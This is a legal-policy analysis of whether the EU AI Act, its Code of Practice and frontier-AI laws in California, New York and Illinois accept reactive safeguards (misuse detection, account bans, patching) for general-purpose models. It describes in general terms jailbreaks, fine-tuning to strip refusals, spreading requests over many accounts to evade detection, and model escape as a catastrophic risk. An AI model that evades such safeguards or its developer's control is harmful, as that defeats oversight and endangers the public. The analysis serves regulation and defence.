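# Post-market monitoring duties and whether regulators accept reactive safeguards against AI misuse

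## Detection, account bans and patching, and the laws that apply to them

A company that releases a capable AI model to the public can expect some people to misuse it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, so developers also look for abuse, ban the people responsible and fix the weaknesses those people used. Before each release, a developer that intends to work this way needs to consider whether a regulator will accept a plan to deal with some misuse after it happens.

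The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that supply the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on "frontier" models, meaning those that took the most computing power to train. None of these four laws forbids a developer from relying on catching misuse after it starts. They differ in what the developer must decide, publish or prove before release, and in the penalties a failure can bring.

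### Reactive and preventive safeguards

Detection, account enforcement and patching are reactive safeguards, meaning they work after misuse has begun. The other two depend on detection. A developer can run automated classifiers over records of use, follow up outside tips and investigate accounts whose requests form a pattern. For example, one account might ask forty questions about culturing a bacterium, each a step further along, when any one of them alone would look like coursework. Account enforcement means warning, restricting or banning users who break the service's rules. Patching means fixing the weakness itself, by retraining the model to refuse the kind of request that got through, adding a filter that detects the trick, or removing a tool that made the misuse possible.

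Detection, account bans and patching all take time, and users keep whatever they obtained in the meantime. A banned person can open another account, and a patch for one trick may leave its variants working. Reactive safeguards also work only while the developer controls access to the model. If it has published the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, it has no logs to read or accounts to close, and it cannot force a fix onto other people's copies.

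Preventive safeguards, such as refusal training, real-time blocking and limits on who gets access, are meant to stop the model from giving harmful help at all. The Code does not make developers choose between preventive and reactive safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists filtering, refusal training and phased access alongside continuous monitoring as measures that a provider should maintain throughout a model's life.

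A real-time filter is preventive, although people often class it as monitoring because it runs on live traffic after release. It reads a request or a draft answer and blocks it before the user receives anything. The same classifier run overnight on the day's logs is reactive, because by then the user has the answer. Reactive measures can still come before harm. For example, a developer that bans an account two weeks into a months-long weapons project has acted after misuse but before harm. A developer writing a case for a regulator understates its protection if it describes a live filter as after-the-fact monitoring, and overstates it if it counts log review as blocking.

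### Product-safety law and disclosure law

Product-safety law, such as the rules for medical devices and toys, sets conditions that a product must meet before it enters the market and duties that apply afterwards. Disclosure law requires a company to publish its plan and report its failures, but leaves the quality of the plan largely to the company.

The AI Act is product-safety law. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, commits each signatory (a provider that has signed the Code) to a full assessment of a model's systemic risks before placing it on the market, and to monitoring from then on. Before release, the signatory must also make an acceptance determination, in which it decides for itself that the risks are acceptable under criteria it has set and justified. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission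 that supervises providers of general-purpose models, receives the company's documents and can challenge them, but it issues no licence.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that compliance still rests partly on providers' own criteria, and that nobody holds providers to account for choices such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing. Her criticism is slightly overstated for signatories, who must describe and justify their acceptance criteria in a framework that the AI Office sees. But it is fair about the standard itself, since a developer that relies on bans and patches also drafts the criteria for judging whether they are enough.

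California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is a disclosure law. Davis Wright Tremaine calls it one in the title of *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The statute (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about a narrow class of critical safety incidents, and refrain from misleading statements. The statute sets no level of risk above which a company must withhold a model.

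A large developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own published framework, so the Attorney General can enforce a promise in that framework to investigate and ban abusive accounts.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, with additions that move them somewhat closer to product regulation. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the RAISE Act as amended in 2026, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact persons, not safety, although the filing requirement resembles a condition of market entry. Illinois has the same requirement and goes further than the other two states, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires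 each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year.

California's legislature had considered the same idea. An earlier version of SB 53 included annual outside audits from 2030, but the final version does not (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Cooley (2026), a law firm, reads the Illinois audit as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended, but the statutory wording is more modest. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and transparency requirements, and assesses its internal controls. An auditor could therefore find that a company bans accounts as its framework promises without assessing whether bans are enough. New York's RAISE Act contains no minimum standards for frameworks, but a bill Senator Gounardes has introduced in the State Senate would have regulators set them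 by July 2028.

### Coverage, dates and penalties

The table is current as of 4 December 2026. The state figures come from the three statutes, and the AI Act ceiling comes from Article 101 of the regulation as adopted in 2024.

| Regime | Coverage | Status on 4 December 2026 | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models; the Act presumes this class above 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute; no revenue threshold | Duties in force since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
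| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: models above 10^26 operations. Large frontier developers: also more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Attorney General; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
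| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General, with the state's emergency management and homeland security agency | Same amounts as New York |

The EU Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, while the American state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed when writing it that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute prints with the chapter, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the EU threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it. The state laws count compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well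 as from the original training run, so a developer can pass 10^26 by continuing to train a model that started below it.

Revenue matters only under the state laws. A frontier developer with $500 million or less in revenue must still publish a basic report with each model and report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty provisions in all three statutes apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a very large model and little income therefore has duties under these laws but faces no civil penalty for breaching them.

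The penalties also differ widely in size. A provider with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face an EU fine of up to €300 million, while California's Attorney General could recover at most $1 million per violation. The AI Office can also demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures, which are powers the state laws do not give their enforcers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the AI Office's powers began.

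Many summaries of New York's RAISE Act are out of date because they describe a version that never took effect. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the main changes were to replace a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test, move the start to January 2027, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

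Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives its start date as 1 January 2027. The disclosure statement is due that day. Incident reporting should begin then too, since the statute sets no later date for it. Large developers have another year before they must publish a framework. Their first audits begin at the same time or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

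The state laws also share a narrow idea of what they are guarding against. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
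- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Ordinary fraud and harassment fall far below that line, no matter how many accounts a developer bans for them. A hacker who directs a model step by step probably falls outside the second item too, because a person is overseeing the conduct. The definition also excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. These three statutes therefore have little bearing on how a developer responds to most everyday misuse, but they matter for the extreme cases, where late detection does the most harm.

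### Who has signed the Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way for providers to show compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, the Act's obligations still bind them, as Kroet (2025) noted when the first names came out.

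Kroet counted about 26 companies at that point. As of 9 September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories do not supply models near the systemic-risk threshold, so the Safety and Security chapter has no practical effect on them. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta refused the entire Code, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories, according to TechInformed.

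A company outside the Code owes the same duties under the Act. It gives up the legal certainty that signatories have, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) put it, and must demonstrate compliance by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". The Commission uses that phrase about the two chapters xAI declined to sign, but does not list which means would qualify. A signatory that relies on account enforcement can show that it follows the Code's specific measures on monitoring and corrective action. Meta, as a non-signatory, would have to argue from the Act itself that its detection and patching keep systemic risk under control. The AI Office would probably compare Meta's approach with the Code anyway, since it has no other approved standard of similar detail.

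### Duties on models and duties on systems

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built with it, such as a chatbot or a tool for ranking job applicants. The duties in the table apply to models, and the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to providers of models "and not AI systems", according to its second recital.

Most reactive safeguards belong to the product rather than the model. Logs and user accounts, for example, are features of a chatbot or a developer platform. Under the same recital, however, signatories should take account of the system architecture and other software around the model, because these affect how well safety mitigations work. A provider can therefore include the monitoring on its own service in its case for the model. By the same reasoning, it has to consider customers' products that run the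 model, where it may see much less of what users do.

The distinction also determines which dates apply. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which are those used in fields such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement or as safety components of regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models kept their timetable, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

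Since 2 December 2026, however, the Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that removing such content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough". She was defending a ban on one kind of output, which lawmakers had already decided not to tolerate in any amount, whereas the rules for general-purpose models leave the provider to set and justify the tolerable level of risk.

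## Justifying release under the EU rules

The duty to justify a release starts from Article 55 of the AI Act, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces. Paragraph 1(a) requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate the model using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model as a hostile user would, so that the provider can identify and mitigate systemic risks. Paragraph 1(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.

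Neither provision ranks prevention above reaction. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, which marks the July 2026 changes), so any measure that lowers either can reasonably count as mitigation. A provider that bans a would-be poisoner halfway through a series of questions has made harm less likely, even though the model answered some of them.

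The European Commission's *Article 92*, on the AI Office's power to evaluate models itself, does mention prevention. Under it, the Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, its safeguards for preventing systemic risks and its other measures to mitigate them. A provider should expect questions about prevention, but the wording gives preventive safeguards no more weight than the other measures.

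CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should meet these requirements. The Code of Practice supplies the detail for signatories.

### From risk tiers to a release decision

The Safety and Security chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment at least once before placing a model on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and starts again. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people.

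For each of these four, Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do. The signatory may add other metrics, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A tier might be, for example, the ability to guide someone with a biology degree through making a known pathogen.

A model stays in a tier defined only by capability even if the signatory detects and bans abusers, because the model can still do the same things. Reactive safeguards matter at the next stage, when the signatory decides whether the risk at that tier is acceptable. Measure 1.1 requires the signatory's framework to describe, at a high level, the mitigations the signatory would need at each tier. A signatory that intends to rely on detection and bans should therefore include them in the framework under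 the relevant tier before a model reaches it.

The signatory must also justify how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. This is difficult for reactive safeguards because the obvious criteria measure how fast the company responds rather than the danger to the public. A promise to ban abusive accounts within 24 hours is measurable, but the company would still have to show what a user could obtain in that time and why the remaining risk is tolerable.

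The acceptance determination has to include a safety margin, but the Code does not specify its size. Signatories must allow for three kinds of error: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have understated what it can do, and people may circumvent, deactivate or subvert the mitigations. If a company's log review catches nine out of ten test accounts within a week, the company cannot simply use that rate as its estimate, because the margin has to cover the tenth account, banned users who return under new names, and the chance that real attackers are harder to spot than the test accounts.

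Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with release only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable prior to proceeding". It must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add mitigations and assess the risks again.

The provider must act "prior to proceeding", but the phrase does not require every safeguard to take effect before release. A monitoring service that will catch misuse in the third month can count towards the decision if it is ready by launch day, but a plan to hire investigators after release cannot. The words "will remain" also give patching a role, since attackers keep finding new methods and a model's defences weaken without updates.

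### Which safeguards count as mitigations

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code's two examples of such pressure are fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to remove its refusals, and jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse.

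The measure lists eight kinds of mitigation as examples. Some are clearly preventive, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse. Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs can be preventive or reactive, depending on whether it runs live or on the day's logs. Staged access combines both, because a provider can release the model to vetted users first and widen access based on post-market monitoring.

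Account bans and rapid patching are not on the list, but they are not excluded, because the list gives only examples and its last entry covers other emerging mitigations. Both also resemble measures that the Code mentions. Patching a released model by retraining it to refuse a newly discovered trick uses the same technique as refusal training before launch. A ban enforces usage restrictions, which Measure 4.2 gives as one way to limit a release.

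A signatory could also cite the chapter's sixth recital, which favours recognising alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, but it would have to show that its method does so. Under the first recital, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art.

Post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5 gives the signatory information to judge whether a risk is still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. A company that describes only its monitoring programme has explained how it will learn of misuse, but not what will reduce it. Log review done for monitoring can also serve as a mitigation if the company explains who acts on the findings and how quickly.

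### What goes into the Model Report

The signatory justifies release to the AI Office in its Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, it must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and how it decided to proceed. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

A company that relies on reactive safeguards can name such conditions quite precisely:

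- a jailbreak spreads on public forums faster than engineers can patch it;
- flagged accounts outnumber what the investigators can review;
- a large customer negotiates a contract under which the provider keeps no logs;
- someone steals the model's weights.

If one of the listed conditions occurs, the company has grounds to update the report. This gives the company a reason to keep the list short, so an official reading the report should check for missing conditions.

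Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to describe all its safety mitigations, how they meet the robustness requirement and what their limitations are. The signatory must also compare the risk with its mitigations in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. A large gap between the two means the case for release depends heavily on the safeguards. Under Appendix 3.3, the more the decision depends on a particular safeguard, the more thoroughly the signatory has to test it.

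The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, it may accept the full report up to 15 business days late. The signatory must still provide without delay an interim report justifying the release. But the full description of its mitigations, required by Measure 7.3, can wait for the full report, so the AI Office might not see how the monitoring and enforcement work until three weeks after the public gets access.

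### How much of the case can rest on detection and patching

These measures allow two readings. On an outcome-based reading, detection and patching may provide much of the justification for release, as long as the risk meets the signatory's criteria with those safeguards in place. Article 55 requires mitigation without specifying the kind, the examples in Measure 5.1 are open-ended, and the signatory sets its own criteria. On this reading, a company meets the Code's requirements if it can show that its bans keep expected harm below a threshold it has set and justified.

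On a prevention-first reading, reactive safeguards are secondary. The signatory must find the risk acceptable before release, and its safeguards must withstand jailbreaks, whereas detection usually begins after a jailbreak has worked. The chapter's seventh recital also recognises the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. This is relevant to detection because no company has complete data on how well it would catch a type of attack that nobody has tried.

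The timing argument is the weaker part of the prevention-first reading. A decision before release relies on a forecast, which can include what the company will do afterwards. Staged access depends on this, because the company admits a small group of users and learns from what they do before admitting more.

The robustness requirement is a more serious obstacle, but it does not rule out reactive safeguards. It applies to mitigations, and a detection system can be robust or fragile. A company could test whether its investigators still catch attackers who spread a project over twenty accounts, disguise each request as coursework or buy a new identity after every ban. To rely on the result, it would also have to show that the investigators catch them early enough to stop the harm.

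The outcome-based reading fits the wording better, because Measures 4.1, 4.2 and 5.1 do not rank safeguards by when they act. But a company that applies this reading honestly will still have to rely mainly on prevention for some risks. Which risks those are depends largely on whether anyone can interrupt or repair the harm after the model has provided assistance.

Appendix 1.2.2 of the chapter lists characteristics that help to separate these cases, including whether a risk can materialise faster than mitigations can keep up, whether the damage is difficult or impossible to reverse, and whether a few actors can cause disproportionate harm. Signatories use the appendix to identify systemic risks, but no measure calls for using it to choose safeguards. Still, a company that calls a harm irreversible in one part of its Model Report will struggle to defend late correction in another.

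#### Biological weapons

With biological weapons, one successful attacker could kill many people, and nobody can undo an outbreak. Banning a user also doesn't take back a working method they already have. Speed is less of a problem because the laboratory work would probably take weeks or months, which could give a provider time to notice the pattern of misuse and alert the authorities.

But a detection rate that would be excellent against fraud may be far too low for a model with strong biological capabilities. If a company catches 95 of every 100 serious attempts at misuse, five continue, and one may be enough to cause severe harm. The case for releasing such a model therefore has to rest mainly on live blocking and limits on access, with detection as a second line of defence.

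#### Cyber misuse

Cyber misuse is more varied. A criminal who uses a model to write phishing messages or find badly protected servers tends to harm many victims one after another, some of whom can restore their systems from backups. Repeated attacks also give the provider more chances to identify the account. Banning it after the tenth victim may spare the next hundred, so detection can considerably reduce the total harm.

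Blocking requests also does more harm in this field, because a request to find a flaw in software may come from the person responsible for fixing it. The Code's sixth recital encourages methods that address risks while keeping beneficial capabilities, although its example comes from biology. A provider can reasonably argue for answering some of these requests and monitoring the account afterwards.

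That argument weakens as the attacks get larger. The Code's cyber risk covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, so ordinary phishing may fall outside it. An automated intrusion could finish within hours, before anyone reads the day's logs, and the damage to a hospital or a power grid could be permanent. A provider might therefore rely on monitoring for a model that finds flaws, but need strict access controls for one that can carry out a whole attack by itself.

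A company whose model is strong in both biology and cyber offence may have to make two different cases in one Model Report. Good figures for banning cybercriminals would be weak evidence that its biological safeguards are adequate.

### Models with published weights

A provider that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its reactive safeguards, because it no longer controls access to the model. It may still learn of misuse, since some of the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5, such as watching public forums and known malware, don't require access to logs. But it can do little in response beyond improving the next version, because taking the model off its own website would not affect existing copies.

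The Code still requires these providers to mitigate risk. Commitment 6, which covers security against theft, stops applying to a model once its weights are public, but Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, has no such exception. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the robustness of safeguards depends on the release and distribution strategy. Appendix 1.3.3 also lists a model's vulnerability to having its guardrails removed as a source of systemic risk.

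Publishing the weights also calls for a wider safety margin. Anyone who has them can try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning, and others may make the model more capable after release. The signatory has to allow for both, and it cannot recall the model if its estimate proves too low.

On either reading of the Code, then, the provider has to justify release almost entirely by what it does before publication. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model lacks the knowledge. It can also show that even a version of the model without refusals stays within an acceptable risk tier.

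Appendix 2 lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the company must know of no difference in safety mitigations that could materially increase the risk. A company that already offers the model through an API (which lets customers use it on the company's own servers) usually could not rely on its earlier assessment in this way, because release would end all monitoring and account enforcement.

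Staged access is one way to learn from live use before deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Measure 5.1 gives the example of not making the weights available for download at first, which allows a provider to offer the model through an API and study misuse. This evidence is useful but limited, because people with the weights can remove the refusals and filters that API users face. Six months with little misuse through the API may therefore be due more to the safeguards than to the model.

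### Criticism that providers set their own criteria

The outcome-based reading gives considerable power to the company that writes the criteria. ALLAI, an advocacy organisation that took part in consultations on the chapter, says in its paper *GPAI Code of Practice* that it is unacceptable for providers to define the risk tiers and acceptance criteria. It argues that commercial actors should not decide which risks to society are tolerable. It also regards all systemic risks as inherently unacceptable, and wants any provider that releases a model despite such risks to show what public benefit it brings.

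The claim that no systemic risk is ever acceptable is hard to reconcile with Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but not to eliminate them. ALLAI's objection to who decides what risk is acceptable is much stronger. A company that has invested heavily in detection has an obvious interest in criteria that detection can satisfy, and the Code sets no common maximum for the risk that may remain.

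The independent experts who chaired the drafting did not directly answer this objection in their statement, which the Future of Life Institute prints with the chapter. They mentioned difficult trade-offs and challenging legal constraints but did not connect either to the acceptance criteria. They also called for regular reviews of the Code (for instance, every two years), continuing guidance from the AI Office, and more staff for its AI safety unit, bringing the total to 100. These recommendations suggest an indirect reply, which is that companies propose the criteria and a stronger regulator tests and tightens them over time.

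CSET offers a more direct defence, arguing that although providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, criteria fixed in advance stop them from adjusting it when a release decision approaches. It also notes that recent assessments had found that almost no frontier companies had defined acceptable-risk thresholds.

That defence is sound but limited, because signatories can revise their frameworks. A company could loosen a criterion some time before a launch if it could still justify the result. The Code would require it to record the change and the reasons for it in a dated changelog, and to give the AI Office the unredacted revised framework within five business days of approving it internally. The regulator would therefore see a convenient change and have to decide whether to challenge it.

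### The ban on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material

EU lawmakers wrote the standard themselves for one kind of misuse. From 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence.

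The Commission did not propose this ban in November 2025. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council introduced it in its March 2026 negotiating position, while Parliament proposed an equivalent ban on non-consensual intimate content. The final text sets out the conditions in more detail than either version.

Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes the ban as "nuanced", and for providers it depends on the kind of system. A provider may not supply a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. Safeguards are no defence there. For other systems, such as a general image generator, the final wording in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text sets two conditions, and the ban applies only if the system meets both:

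- the prohibited output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards "to reliably prevent" that output and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

Liability for a general image generator therefore depends on whether the provider has preventive measures in place. A provider that only deletes images and bans users after complaints does not meet the standard. Because the provision joins prevention and correction with "and", a provider with good filters but no means of responding to reported misuse would probably fail it too.

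The ban does not make a provider liable for every image that gets through. Under recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The provider must account for known and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass its safeguards. Recitals guide how a regulation is interpreted but do not have the force of its articles, so the phrase "reliably prevent" still governs.

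The same recital lists measures that could help to prevent the material. They include refusal training, content filters, abuse detection, and "notice and action" mechanisms, through which people report content and the provider responds. The last two could qualify as prevention if catching one user stops further images from being made. A provider would still have to demonstrate that effect, and a complaints form alone would be unlikely to achieve it.

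The rules for open-source systems are also more explicit than in the Code. The Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from Article 5. When people circumvent the safeguards, recital 12 requires only corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and the way the provider released it, and gives open-source releases as an example. The publisher of an open image generator therefore still has to build in prevention, but it may have to do less to correct problems after release.

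Article 55 has no equivalent of "reliably prevent". This is fairly weak evidence that lawmakers deliberately left model providers free to choose whether to use preventive safeguards, since Article 55 dates from 2024 and covers a much wider range of risks than a rule about two kinds of content.

Some companies will have to satisfy both sets of rules. The Code includes non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material among the examples signatories draw on when identifying systemic risks. A company that supplies both a large model and an image tool built on it may therefore assess this misuse under its own criteria in its Model Report, and then have to meet an external standard under Article 5.

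## What California, New York and Illinois require before release

A signatory of the EU Code must decide that a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe how they make such decisions, but none sets a level of risk above which a developer must withhold a model. The California and New York legislatures had each passed a bill with such a limit, but neither limit became binding law.

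### The release bans that did not survive

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis of a later bill, SB 53, SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols before training a model, including the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

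SB 1047 would still have allowed reactive safeguards. How much risk a model poses depends partly on how well the developer monitors it, so a company could have cited its investigators and account bans in its defence. But even a company that kept every promise it had made could have broken the law if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest models and applied strict standards even to their most basic functions. He also wanted rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do. He still supported prevention, writing that "proactive guardrails should be implemented".

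Newsom then commissioned a group of academics to propose an alternative. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), recommended a system for reporting incidents and more transparency about risks and mitigations. SB 53 put much of that into law. The committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

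New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to have appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm and barred them from deploying a model that would create such a risk. A 2026 amendment removed the ban before it took effect and replaced most of the act with provisions modelled on SB 53. Illinois's later law has no ban either.

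### What a frontier AI framework must cover

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists ten topics that a large developer's frontier AI framework has to cover. Four of them bear directly on reactive safeguards:

- how the developer applies mitigations, based on its assessment of whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- how it reviews whether those mitigations are adequate when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
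- how it uses third parties to assess whether the mitigations work;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

The statute does not say what makes a mitigation adequate, so a framework that relied entirely on log review, account bans and patching would probably qualify. A document with no mitigations is unlikely to qualify, because the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The Assembly committee says developers simply have to explain "whether and how" they assess and mitigate those risks, which suggests that a company could admit to doing nothing and probably goes too far.

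A developer that relies on catching users who get past its model's refusals should describe detection and account enforcement as mitigations, which makes them part of what it reviews before release. Incident response is mostly the wrong place to describe bans and patches, because most critical safety incidents involve actual death or injury. If a user obtains instructions for making a nerve agent but the company bans him before he hurts anyone, the response plan for those incidents may never apply.

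That review is the closest SB 53 comes to the Code's acceptance determination, but the consequences of a bad result depend on what the developer has promised. Suppose a developer runs 50 simulated weapons projects through its service and its investigators catch 30. If its framework commits it to withholding the model until they catch 45, releasing the model would break the law. If the framework only requires senior managers to consider the test results, the developer can release the model once they have done so.

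This gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to reviewing every flagged account within 24 hours risks a penalty each time it falls behind, while a commitment to "monitor for misuse" is very hard to break. An earlier version of SB 53, which CalMatters reproduces, required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final version requires them to describe how they "approach" each topic.

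Anyone judging a framework should therefore look for commitments an outsider could check. For detection and bans, these would include how much traffic the company reviews, what leads to a ban, how quickly investigators must act and what happens when they fall behind. A framework without any of these may still comply with SB 53, but the Attorney General would have little to enforce.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and can change them at any time. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. So it could relax a commitment on account reviews shortly before a launch, and the public might not learn of the change until after the model's release. The EU's AI Office can challenge such a change, but SB 53 gives no California agency that power.

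A developer can also redact the published version where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It might well redact its detection methods, since an attacker who knows which patterns trigger an investigation can avoid them. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 lacks the provision in SB 1047 that would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, so the Attorney General would presumably have to rely on general powers of investigation.

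### The transparency report at release

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way for people to contact the company. The restrictions matter for account enforcement because the company bans people for breaking them.

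A large developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model.

The company can put all this in its system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model. It does not need anyone's approval, and it can publish the card and release the model at the same time, so someone may misuse the model before any official has read the card.

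It is unclear whether the report must include evidence that the safeguards work. The Assembly committee describes the report as covering evaluations of how effective the mitigations are, as outlined in the framework, but the statute mentions only "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework. So a developer that has never promised to measure how much misuse its investigators miss can probably leave that figure out.

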